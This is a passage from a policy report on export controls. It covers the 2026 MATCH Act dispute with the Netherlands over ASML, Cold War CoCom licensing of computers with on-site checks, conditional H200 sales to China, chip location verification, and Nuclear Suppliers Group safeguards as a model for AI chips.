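That same month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV machine might be operating in China. ASML denied that one had reached the country (Gore-Langton (2026), *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

### Congress sets a deadline

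Members of Congress who thought the allies were too slow introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026. AIP's bill tracker entry, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), lists 19 Republican and nine Democratic co-sponsors in the House. The Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee and the Democratic leader support the Senate version, according to Tom's Hardware.

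The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), in the text drafted for introduction, works in stages:

1. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, American agencies list the equipment and the Chinese factories it covers.
2. Meanwhile they ask the supplier countries to require licences for this equipment and its servicing, and to refuse them.
3. After 150 days the agencies either certify to Congress that every supplier country has complied, or name those that have not. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.
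4. They then apply American controls to equipment from the countries they have named, either directly or by restricting the use of essential American components.
5. If a country later adopts the controls, the agencies may lift the American ones for its exports.

The bill covers all immersion machines, however old or imprecise, and several kinds of etching and deposition tools. The agencies could leave other equipment off the list if China or another hostile country was making a comparable product in high volume when the bill became law, a test CoCom's members would have recognised. However, the bill presumes that many types belong on the list. Existing factories in China remain exempt if their owners come from outside China and the other hostile countries, which would protect Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. The controls would expire after five years.

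A deadline of 150 days is less than half the time the Netherlands took to follow in 2023, but it still gives Chinese companies five months to buy, on top of the months since April. The drafters knew of this risk and required the agencies to certify that any extension serves national security despite the risk of further stockpiling.

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the MATCH Act puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. JPMorgan expects the company to lose about 10% of its forecast 2028 revenue, according to a Taiwanese news report (葉 (2026), *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*).

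On 26 November Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", as translated by the Chinese state news agency (Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026)). The minister wanted the bill out of the defence act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century, and sought support from other EU countries. The EU's trade commissioner also objected, saying allies should settle export controls by consultation. A senior European official told reporters that the White House had answered EU complaints only by saying the bill was Congress's initiative.

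The Dutch effort to keep the bill out of the defence act seems to have failed. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it, along with two other chip bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that negotiators had softened the servicing rule, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban. Both houses still had to vote.

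The Dutch government could order ASML to defy the American rules, as European governments ordered their companies to do in 1982, but the United States is in a stronger position now. Dresser France had most of what it needed to finish its compressors, whereas ASML needs a steady supply of light sources from San Diego and has large American customers. A Dutch order to keep selling to China could therefore cost ASML more than the Chinese market is worth.

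The American case is weaker on fairness. The bill's supporters say it would level the playing field, since American toolmakers lose Chinese orders to foreign competitors. But the Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China while Congress asks ASML to give up sales there. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 in China but still earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. One of the other bills would ban sales of Nvidia's better Blackwell chips for at least 18 months, which would make the American request easier to defend.

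If the bill becomes law, Sjoerdsma intends to ask the administration not to enforce it. As introduced, the bill requires the agencies to act once the deadline and any extension have passed. It also lets them accept allied controls with "the same practical effect" as the American ones, and the two governments would have a lot to negotiate in deciding which controls meet that test.

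## Licensing sales under conditions

CoCom's members allowed hundreds of sales of embargoed goods a year. In the 1970s the Soviet Union bought some of the West's larger computers and, in return, let the sellers' engineers live nearby and monitor the machines. The United States has also licensed sales of some restricted AI chips to China, most recently the H200, on conditions that are easier for the buyer to accept than those the Soviet Union agreed to.

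### Why sell to a rival

The most obvious reason to license sales is money. In 1977 Control Data, an American maker of supercomputers, told Congress that communist countries offered US firms a market of $8–10 billion over ten years, and that one pending sale would support nearly 600 jobs for a year. The historian Mario Daniels describes this and other computer sales in *Safeguarding Détente*, which DAAD (2024), the German academic exchange service, reprinted. The Commerce Department added that foreign sales helped American firms keep their lead. But sellers have an incentive to exaggerate the market and overlook misuse. Time magazine doubted the forecasts because Moscow was short of hard currency and had spent $10 billion on its own computer industry between 1970 and 1975. A government that takes a share of the price, as Washington does with the H200, has some of the same incentives as the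 seller.

Governments also sell to gain influence. American diplomats in Moscow wrote in 1974 that both sides would probably treat computer licences as signals of US trade policy. A refusal would then be a signal too, and when Washington refused to license a computer for Intourist, the Soviet travel agency, in 1975, it had to assure the Soviets that its policy had not changed. Officials who want good relations may therefore approve a machine that they would otherwise refuse. Fred Bucy, whose 1976 report argued for controlling know-how, told the Senate that Americans had deluded themselves in thinking that trade would moderate Soviet behaviour.

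The third reason is to keep the buyer dependent, since a country that can import good computers has less need to develop its own. Control Data made this a business plan, according to Phenomenal World's *Supercomputer* (2021). In the first phase, which it called "limiting indigenous development," the company used contracts that restricted East European governments' dealings with its competitors and discouraged them from designing their own disk drives and printers. Romania set up a joint venture with the company mainly because it hoped to buy a supercomputer for oil exploration. The US government would not support that sale, and the venture lost money.

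Buyers can also learn from what they import. The Soviet Ryad computers copied IBM's 360 series, though they never caught up with IBM. An expert quoted by *Time* suspected that Moscow was buying single examples of the best Western machines to use as models for its own.

Using sales to influence a buyer also works against keeping it dependent. A supplier gains influence only if it can credibly threaten to stop selling, and each threat gives the buyer another reason to build its own industry.

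### From the firm to Paris

Suppose that in 1977 an American company wanted to sell an embargoed computer to a Polish steelworks. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* describes the steps:

1. The application went to the State Department's Office of East-West Trade.
2. Officials from State, Defense, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury reviewed it by the same criteria as other American export licences, with advice from the CIA.
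3. If they disagreed, the case went up to deputy assistant secretaries and then to assistant secretaries.
4. The American delegation took the request to Paris, where the members met every week.
5. The other governments had 18 days to answer. If they needed longer, they got another two weeks automatically, and after that the requesting country could grant extensions a week at a time.
6. If every member agreed, the company could get its licence.

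CoCom approval added an average of 40 days to most American cases. Congress's auditors looked at 76 requests from other countries that the United States received in 1977 and found that it delayed more of them, and for longer, than other members did. American delegates in Paris often could not explain the delays, and some officials in Washington did not know that there were deadlines.

Most requests succeeded:

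| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending | Refused, as a share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 | 0.9% |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 | 1.2% |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 | 3.4% |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 | 2.9% |

In 1977, CoCom refused 31 requests, and the United States had objected to 30 of them. The United States made 419 requests itself that year, and CoCom refused none of them.

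These figures make CoCom look more lenient than it was. The refused sales were larger than average, so they made up 13% of the value that CoCom decided on in 1976 and 8% in 1977. In 1976 firms also withdrew requests worth $187 million, more than the $162 million that CoCom approved. Some of those firms probably expected a refusal. If the US government turned down an American company's request, the case never reached CoCom. The US government made the most important refusals of the decade itself, including the Intourist one.

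Computers made up the largest share of the value of approved exceptions in each year from 1973 to 1977. The official percentages range from 50% to 66% and leave out four very large sales that fell through. They do not match the official totals for all exceptions, which would put computers at slightly more than 100% in 1974.

### Engineers, logs and spare parts

The conditions on sales of large computers began with a British case. International Computers Limited (ICL) wanted to sell two 1906-A computers to a Soviet physics institute at Serpukhov. The United States vetoed the sale in CoCom in November 1970, and the British prime minister, Edward Heath, asked President Nixon to reconsider. Nixon's departments disagreed, and in May 1971 he approved the sale on condition that Britain enforce safeguards.

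A secret directive of March 1974 turned this into a general policy. It raised the speed above which a computer faced special scrutiny from 8 million to 32 million bits a second, and required post-sale checks on machines above the limit and on some below it. Daniels identifies five measures that American officials combined differently from case to case:

- Western specialists could visit the computer, monthly for the largest machines, for up to ten years.
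- The operators recorded every computation and handed the records to the US embassy for intelligence analysts to study.
- The seller reduced the machine's power if it exceeded what the stated use required.
- The buyer could keep only a limited stock of spare parts, so the machine would eventually fail if the seller stopped supplying them.
- In exceptional cases, the seller's employees stayed at the site for years.

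The Soviet Union accepted these conditions "without demur", as *Science* put it at the time, even though it refused to allow international nuclear inspectors on its territory until 1986. It badly needed the computers, since its own best model, the BESM-6, ran at 13 million bits a second.

| Computer | Soviet buyer | Millions of bits a second | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL 1906-A | Serpukhov physics institute | 44 | Approved with conditions, 1971 |
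| IBM 370/158 | Kama River truck factory | 44 | Approved with conditions, 1975 |
| Two IBM 370/158s | Intourist | 88 | Refused, 1975 |
| IBM 370/145 | Intourist | 24.5 | Approved with conditions, 1976 |
| Control Data Cyber 76 | Moscow weather centre | 723.5 | Refused, 1977 |

Intourist's second, smaller computer was below the limit, but the conditions still applied because of its large disk storage. IBM's technicians were to live on site for at least three years with free access at all times. IBM also had to report monthly on how Intourist used the machine and take back the major parts it replaced.

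The companies paid for the checks and disliked them. IBM was uneasy about asking its employees to do surveillance. ICL spent £60,000 to £80,000 a year on the checks at Serpukhov. A German delegate to CoCom calculated that five years of monthly visits to a computer worth 4 million marks would cost 180,000 marks, or 4.5% of the price. A British delegate said ten years of quarterly visits would wipe out the profit. The Americans thought both delegates were exaggerating, and replied that this was "not a cost issue but a security issue".

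China got easier terms on American computers because it refused the strict ones. *Computers for China* (Gong 2025) contrasts two proposed sales. In 1975 the United States refused to let Burroughs sell China its B-7700, a general-purpose machine that would have needed strict on-site checks. It was more willing to approve a Control Data Cyber 172, which was about as sophisticated but would only process seismic data for offshore oil exploration. After long negotiations, the Chinese importer accepted one technician for 18 months, who would not have unrestricted access to the computer. The United States accepted a letter from the importer instead of the usual formal statement about the end user, and approved the sale in October 1976, about a month after Mao's death. Officials described the approval as a gesture of support for the new leadership.

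The terms for China loosened further as American relations with the Soviet Union worsened. In 1979 President Carter suggested to Deng Xiaoping that China lease advanced computers for long periods to get around the controls on sales. In May 1982 the United States and Japan agreed to approve the Hitachi M-180 and IBM 3033 computers for China, although both were powerful enough to help develop nuclear weapons.

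The later agreement between the United States and Japan on supercomputer safeguards had an advantage over these arrangements because companies from the two countries made nearly all the world's supercomputers. If both governments insisted on the same conditions, a buyer could not get easier ones from a competitor, as China could in the 1970s. The advantage lasted only until ordinary workstations passed the agreement's threshold.

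### The Cyber 76 and the 100-millisecond problem

In August 1975 Control Data applied to sell a Cyber 76 to the Soviet weather centre in Moscow, one of three world centres in a United Nations forecasting network. The machine cost $13 million and was more than 16 times as fast as the truck factory's computer. The American military used the same model for nuclear weapons design, missile tracking and codebreaking.

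The company offered more checks than any earlier seller. Two employees would live in Moscow, and one of them would hold the only copy of a modified operating system. The computer would stop if anyone tried to run it with other software, and staff in the United States would monitor it over a communications line.

In June 1976 a panel of 26 government experts unanimously recommended refusing the licence. They argued that the Soviets could run secret calculations in bursts of 100 milliseconds, too short to detect, which would add up to something militarily useful. Control Data answered that 10 hours of secret computing a month would take 12,000 such bursts a day, or one every seven seconds, which would be easy to see in the logs. It also said that nuclear work for the US government took about 450 hours on a Cyber 76. At 10 hours a month, the Soviets would have needed almost four years. The Commerce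 Department still refused the licence on 23 June 1977.

Daniels attributes the stricter standard to the decline of détente. Ten hours a month is about 1.4% of a computer's time, whereas in 1971 another expert panel had concluded that secretly diverting less than about 25% of the Serpukhov computer's capacity would not be worth the Soviets' effort.

But the experts had good reason to abandon the 25% rule, even if Control Data had the stronger argument about milliseconds. A percentage limit allows more secret computing with every new generation of hardware. A quarter of the Cyber 76's capacity was about 180 million bits a second, four times the whole capacity of the truck factory's computer.

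### Did the checks work?

Nobody is known to have caught the Soviet Union breaking its agreements. Control Data told Congress in 1977 that it had never caught a violation, and even the Bucy report, which opposed the system, seemed to accept this.

The evidence is weaker than it sounds because the sellers did most of the checking. The Bucy report pointed out that a company that reported a violation would hurt its own business, and that its employees in Moscow had no diplomatic protection. Still, engineers who worked beside a computer for years would probably have noticed if the buyer had used a quarter of the machine's time for something else. The checks therefore probably prevented large diversions, but little is known about whether they prevented small ones.

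License conditions could not prevent learning. Bucy's main objection was that Soviet programmers and technicians would gain experience from using good computers, and inspectors could not take that experience away. By the end of the decade, the United States had stopped selling large computers to the Soviet Union.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most ambitious modern system of conditional sales. Like the computer rules of 1995, it sorted countries into groups. The 18 partner countries faced almost no limits, while China and other countries under an arms embargo could expect to be refused. Each country in between could import chips with a combined TPP of about 790 million through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count towards this limit.

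A data-centre company could get more chips by accepting security and reporting requirements. If it came from a partner country, it could also build in the capped countries without a licence for each shipment, as long as it kept no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one of them.

This was a sensible way to get buyers to accept checks, because those who accepted more could buy more. But the rule also capped sales to countries such as Poland, a NATO ally, which gave them a reason to look for other suppliers. The Trump administration decided not to enforce the rule 18 months before most of it was formally removed. According to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear during that time whether the parts that had restated older guidance still applied.

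### The H20 and the H200

When the Trump administration began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, the company wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and in August President Trump announced that the government would take 15% of the revenue. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the three months to late October.

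On 8 December 2025 Trump offered China the much stronger H200, this time for a 25% share, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The president said that the policy would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers. The rule that carried it out took effect on 15 January 2026, and its main conditions are:

- The exporter certifies that American customers have enough chips, and sells China no more than half as much of the product as it sells in the United States.
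- An independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips before export.
- The Chinese buyer has procedures for screening its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely.

Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that officials still presume they will refuse licenses for chips sent to China from other countries. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so they have to pass through the United States on their way to China. During the US stop, the laboratory can test them and the government can collect its 25% as an import tariff. The chips probably take this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

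Most of the checks on H200 sales come before delivery, while most of those in the 1970s came after it. The laboratory can confirm an H200's performance, but not how a Chinese company later uses it. The buyer does much of the remaining checking itself. Bucy doubted that sellers would report their customers, and a buyer has even less reason to report itself.

Cost is no longer a good argument against inspection. An order of 10,000 H200s is worth hundreds of millions of dollars and may fit in one data centre, so monthly visits would cost far less than 4.5% of the price. Inspectors could probably detect a large training run, which occupies thousands of chips for weeks. They would have more trouble detecting that a trained model was answering military questions, because each answer takes little computing and looks like ordinary use. The experts in 1976 worried about a similar problem.

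Political pressure on licensing officers has also returned. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve the sales faster. Kessler argued in a BIS statement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

In practice, China has limited the sales more than the American conditions have. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that more buyers had licences but deliveries were negligible. In August Beijing let in the first chips under its own import licences. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the US reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

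According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers by November, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales to China in the quarter to 25 October came from licensed chips in the H200's product family. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced a halt in shipments to China without explaining it or saying whether it was permanent.

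The case for selling chips to keep China dependent assumes that Beijing will allow it. So far Beijing has mostly reserved the home market for Chinese chipmakers, while letting its internet companies use some American chips, many of them abroad. Those companies may still depend on Nvidia, but the sales are doing little to take customers away from Huawei.

### Chips that report their location

Location verification on chips could replace some of an inspector's work. The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced chips have location verification before they are exported. Sellers would also have to report credible signs that someone had moved a chip to an unauthorized location or tampered with it.

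The simplest method measures delay. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal can travel faster than light, so the time this takes limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is no more than 400 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. A round trip from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. An owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer.

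The method fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in another device, and a chip without an internet connection cannot respond. The method also shows only where the chip is. It would not detect a Chinese company renting computing power in Malaysia, because the chip would still be at its licensed location.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that lets data-centre owners check their chips' locations. A compulsory version would be harder to sell in China. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a back door, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that the chip had one. The Soviet Union let American engineers watch its computers because it had no comparable machines of its own, but China can tell its companies to buy from Huawei.

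## Nuclear suppliers: making inspection a condition of sale

The checks on Western computers in the Soviet Union covered only the imported machine. Under Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) policy since 1992, a country without nuclear weapons that wants to buy a reactor from a member must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all its peaceful nuclear activity, including at facilities it built itself. No government has yet attached a comparable condition to AI chips.

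### What a buyer has to accept

The IAEA publishes the group's guidelines in the document series INFCIRC/254. Part 1, known as the trigger list, covers goods made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors, their fuel, and equipment for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from spent fuel (reprocessing). The name comes from an older suppliers' committee and, as a United Nations (2000) paper explains, means that exporting a listed item triggers safeguards.

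Under the IAEA's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2003), a supplier should approve a sale only after the buyer's government has formally promised not to use the item in a nuclear explosive. The buyer also has to guard the material against theft and accept limits on passing it on.

The most demanding condition is full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all the buyer's nuclear activities. In the 1970s suppliers usually asked to inspect only what they had sold. A country with one imported reactor and one home-built reactor could generate electricity with the first and make plutonium for bombs in the second. The imported reactor would help the weapons programme by freeing the home-built one, even though nobody had misused the import.

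Chips are just as interchangeable. A Chinese company could use licensed H200s for its shopping website and move its Huawei chips to military work without breaking any condition on the H200s. A full-scope rule would require the company to open all its data centres to inspection before it could buy any American chips.

Enrichment and reprocessing plants have stricter rules, because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium to about 4% for a power station or 90% for a bomb. The version of the guidelines published by the IAEA (2011) requires the buyer of such a plant to accept safeguards "in perpetuity" and to run effective export controls of its own. Members have sold very few of these plants since 1975.

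Part 2 of the guidelines dates from 1992. The year before, inspectors had discovered a secret Iraqi weapons programme that relied on dual-use goods, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013). VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* counts about 65 items on the first dual-use list, including precision machine tools, special steels and vacuum pumps. Selling one of these items does not trigger inspection. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology*, licensing officers have to judge whether the item could make a "major contribution" to a nuclear explosive or to nuclear work outside safeguards.

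Members also agreed that before approving a dual-use sale another member had refused, they would consult that member. Wassenaar has no such rule, so the NSG is a working precedent for the modest successor to CoCom described earlier.

Changing the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines takes consensus. Since 1997 the IAEA has offered countries an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit places that the government has not declared as nuclear sites. Most members want to make the protocol a condition of supply, but a few have blocked this for years (Bowen 2021, *Stronger International Safeguards as a Condition of Supply to Nuclear Energy Programs*). Brazil, one of the members, has not accepted the protocol.

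### Did the controls keep anyone from a bomb?

The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that they did. She traced the supplier of every reactor and every enrichment or reprocessing plant she could find, 1,699 facilities in all, using records from 20 archives. She then compared this trade with the number of countries that acquired the bomb:

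| Period | Countries that acquired nuclear weapons | State of the market |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–74 | 7 | Suppliers competed with few restrictions |
| 1975–90 | 2 | The NSG restricted enrichment and reprocessing sales |
| 1991–2014 | 1, while South Africa gave up its weapons | Almost no such sales; full-scope safeguards on new ones |

She attributes this to competition among suppliers, which weakens the conditions of sale. If five countries offer reactors, the one that insists on inspection will lose the order. India exploited this competition in the 1950s. Its chief nuclear scientist accepted an invitation to Moscow in 1955 while the Americans were arranging to build a reactor near Bombay, and Indian officials then told the Americans what the Soviet Union could offer. India also played Britain and France against each other. It refused international safeguards on its imports and made its first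 plutonium in 1964.

South Korea tried to do the same too late. It began trying to buy a French reprocessing plant and Canadian reactors after President Nixon reduced the American military presence in Asia. American analysts thought South Korea could have a weapon within ten years. In 1975 the United States got France to agree to withdraw its offer in return for compensation, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors. The United States also threatened to stop financing reactors it had already sold to South Korea. South Korea began to back down in January 1976 and had given up by 1981.

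The case is good evidence that suppliers acting together can stop a programme, but weaker evidence that the NSG as an organisation stopped this one. The group was only a few months old, and the United States made the threats. The NSG then held no regular meetings between 1978 and 1991, most of the period when Gheorghe credits it with slowing the spread of weapons. Iraq bought much of its nuclear equipment in those years.

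Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, attributes the same decline to American laws of the late 1970s that made sanctions on would-be nuclear states much more credible. Countries that depended on the United States therefore never started a weapons programme and were never sanctioned for one. Sanctions fell mostly on countries like North Korea that had little to lose, which makes sanctions look useless. South Korea fits this account at least as well as it fits Gheorghe's.

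In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer who once advised the State Department, doubts that controls on technology can do much. He studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. He concluded that nearly any country could build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or materials that exporters can control.

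Enriching uranium for a bomb had become a much smaller task. The wartime American enrichment plant at Oak Ridge employed some 12,000 people and had 44 acres under one roof. Kemp, quoted in the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), writes that by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

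American officials had known about the risk of centrifuge proliferation for decades. Around 1960 the contractor Union Carbide told the US Atomic Energy Commission that a small secret centrifuge plant "would not be too difficult" to build, even for a fairly underdeveloped country. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* adds that the contractor expected foreign help to speed up the work. But in the same year the University of Virginia produced an unclassified report by the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe describing a working centrifuge, and a government clearing house released it to the public. Australia's centrifuge programme began a few years later with two people. The head of Iraq's programme said he got his copy of the report from an Italian.

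Gheorghe and Kemp disagree most clearly about countries that stopped short of building nuclear weapons. Gheorghe thinks many would have built them if they could have bought the equipment. Kemp points to countries like Sweden and Italy, which developed centrifuges but built no bomb, and concludes that governments should address the reasons countries want the bomb. They also disagree about Iran and North Korea, which bought enrichment technology from Pakistan. Gheorghe treats the purchases as proof that the two countries had no other way to get it, whereas Kemp's argument implies that they could have developed it without those purchases, perhaps more slowly.

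Every dedicated weapons project that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Most later projects failed, and the three that succeeded took about 17 years on average. Technology had become easier to get by then, so something other than access to it must have slowed the later projects.

The controls are one candidate. Lisa Langdon Koch, a political scientist, argued in *Frustration and Delay* (2019) that supply controls matter largely through their secondary effects, even where they don't stop a programme. In *Nuclear Decisions* (2023) she studied nine programmes as a series of decisions to speed up or turn back, rather than as one continuous push to build a bomb. She divides the nuclear age into three periods, the most restrictive of which began in 1975. On this view, delay helps because it gives a government more chances to change its mind, as South Korea's did. The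 evidence for some of her cases is thin, though, because historians know little about what officials told their leaders in private.

Bad management is the other possible explanation. Kemp says that running a research programme is still hard, and names Libya and possibly Iraq as countries whose institutions held them back. He adds that technology barriers can make such weaknesses worse. The best reading of the whole record seems to be that controls cause a competent country some delay and expense, and may defeat an incompetent one. China's chip industry is much closer to the competent case, so the nuclear record gives little reason to expect that denial alone would stop it.

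### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch company that did research for Urenco, a European enrichment firm. In 1975 he returned to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and the names of parts suppliers. Pakistan bought many of the parts in Europe, often legally, because the control lists named centrifuges but not their unfinished parts. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan and from there to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

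Khan's Libyan order was the largest. Libya wanted about 10,000 centrifuges, and his partners divided the work among several countries:

- A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts to drawings from the network.
- A trading company in Dubai took in the parts and sent them on.
- Workshops in Turkey supplied motors and electronics.
- An engineering firm in South Africa built the pipework that would feed uranium gas to the centrifuges.

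In October 2003 American and European officials had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to an Italian port, where they found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, saying he had acted without his government's approval. Gheorghe notes that many experts doubt that claim because the government had shown an interest in exporting centrifuges.

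The network operated in countries inside the NSG as well as outside it. Turkey and South Africa were members, while Malaysia was not and had no comprehensive export control law until 2010. The network lasted as long as it did partly because an official in any one country saw only an order for motors or aluminium tubes. In April 2004 the UN Security Council responded by requiring every country to have export controls, and the NSG adopted its catch-all for unlisted items that year.

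After years of buying centrifuge parts, Libya still had no working enrichment plant because it lacked the engineers to assemble thousands of them and make them spin together at very high speed. A smuggled AI chip, by contrast, arrives finished, and a Chinese data-centre company already employs people who know how to use it.

### The exemption for India

In 2008 the NSG exempted India from its most important rule, the requirement for full-scope safeguards. India's 1974 nuclear test had prompted the group's creation. President George W. Bush wanted a closer partnership with India and had promised it civilian nuclear trade in 2005. India had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and would not give up its weapons, so it could not accept full-scope safeguards. The United States therefore needed all the other members to agree to an exception.

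Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest and gave way under heavy American pressure on 6 September 2008. In return, India put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection, repeated its promise not to test, and agreed not to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it.

Supporters of the deal could say that it brought more reactors under inspection than before, and that India had a good record of not passing on its technology. Critics answered that India had little uranium of its own, and that importing fuel for the 14 inspected reactors would let it keep all of that uranium for the other eight and for weapons. The critics seem right about the effect of importing fuel, but that doesn't mean India wanted many more bombs.

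The exemption for India did more damage as a precedent. The Carnegie Endowment describes it as breaking the link between the NSG and the treaty. China kept selling reactors to Pakistan, which is also outside the treaty, maintaining that it had agreed to the sales before joining the group in 2004. China also opposes India's admission to the group, which Washington and Moscow support. Mark Hibbs (2017) finds that the NSG avoided such geopolitical quarrels for its first twenty years, even though its leading members were Cold War enemies.

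The consensus requirement did not protect the rule, because the group's most powerful member was the one asking for the exception. American companies gained little from the exception, and 15 years later none had started building a reactor in India. Anyone designing a strict rule for AI chips should expect the same kind of pressure from Washington, as the H200 sales have shown.

### Counting plutonium and counting chips

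Nuclear inspectors work much like auditors. They compare what a plant should contain with what they can measure:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40, ships 50 and has 88 left at year's end. It should have 90, so 2 kilograms are missing. Because the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, this gap would be worth investigating but not an emergency. Inspectors also use seals and cameras, and take samples for lab tests.

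The same accounting works for chips. They have serial numbers, and a data centre with thousands of them is hard to hide because it needs so much electricity and cooling. An inspector could also audit the hours the chips run. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the owner's records account for only 95% of those hours, the missing time equals 500 chips running all month.

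The records may be false, and inspectors would struggle to check them. A laboratory can tell from a speck of dust how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but chips keep no trace of past calculations unless someone has designed them to, so examining an ordinary chip won't show whether it
helped to design a missile or recommended films. Chips also sit idle for innocent reasons, which leaves gaps in the records much larger than the 10 hours a month that worried American experts about the Cyber 76.

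Timely detection is also harder for AI than for nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors aim to detect diverted material before a country can turn it into a weapon, which takes weeks or months. Once a developer has trained an AI model, it can copy the weights to another country in hours, so finding the secret training run a month later would not undo it.

Making inspection a condition of sale also requires a body that can carry out the inspections. The IAEA has safeguards agreements with more than 180 countries, and its inspectors have had legal rights of access for decades. No comparable inspectorate exists for AI, and location checks on chips would not substitute for one.

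Inspecting AI chips would be a bigger job than inspecting nuclear facilities because there are more buyers. Gheorghe's 1,699 nuclear facilities cover the whole world over about 70 years, and governments or large utilities owned most of them. The roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 were one company's product for one country. These figures exaggerate the difference, since inspectors would visit data centres rather than individual chips, and a threshold could exempt small data centres. But large data centres serve thousands of customers whose business secrets an inspector might see, whereas a nuclear power station sells only electricity.

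A reactor runs for 40 years or more, and plutonium stays usable far longer, which is why the guidelines ask for safeguards in perpetuity. An AI chip may be of little interest after five or six years, so inspectors could then stop watching it. Fast obsolescence also gives suppliers leverage, because buyers have to come back for new chips every few years and a supplier can refuse anyone who broke the terms last time.

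Romania showed how much such repeat business can matter. In the mid-1980s it stopped letting inspectors carry out its safeguards agreements. By the early 1990s it could not get fresh fuel for its two research reactors and had little choice but to keep to a civilian programme. Suppliers of AI chips would lose this leverage if buyers could get the next generation elsewhere, and China is trying to make that possible.

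### Restraining the suppliers too

The full-scope rule applies only to countries without nuclear weapons. Four of the NSG's seven founders had nuclear weapons and gave up nothing by joining. The Soviet stockpile roughly doubled in the decade after the group first met. The rules didn't restrict suppliers' own research either. General Electric bought the rights to an Australian process for enriching uranium with lasers in 2006, and Acton, in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, recalls that few people took much notice. The process might one day make secret plants harder to find, but the NSG's rules gave other members no say in whether an American company developed it at home.

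West Germany and Japan complained in the 1960s that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not their American competitors. In 1967, President Johnson made one gesture towards equal treatment by offering to let the IAEA inspect American nuclear sites as well, except those with direct importance for national security. The offer made the treaty easier to accept but did not limit American weapons. It took effect in 1980, and the agency has inspected only a few of the sites.

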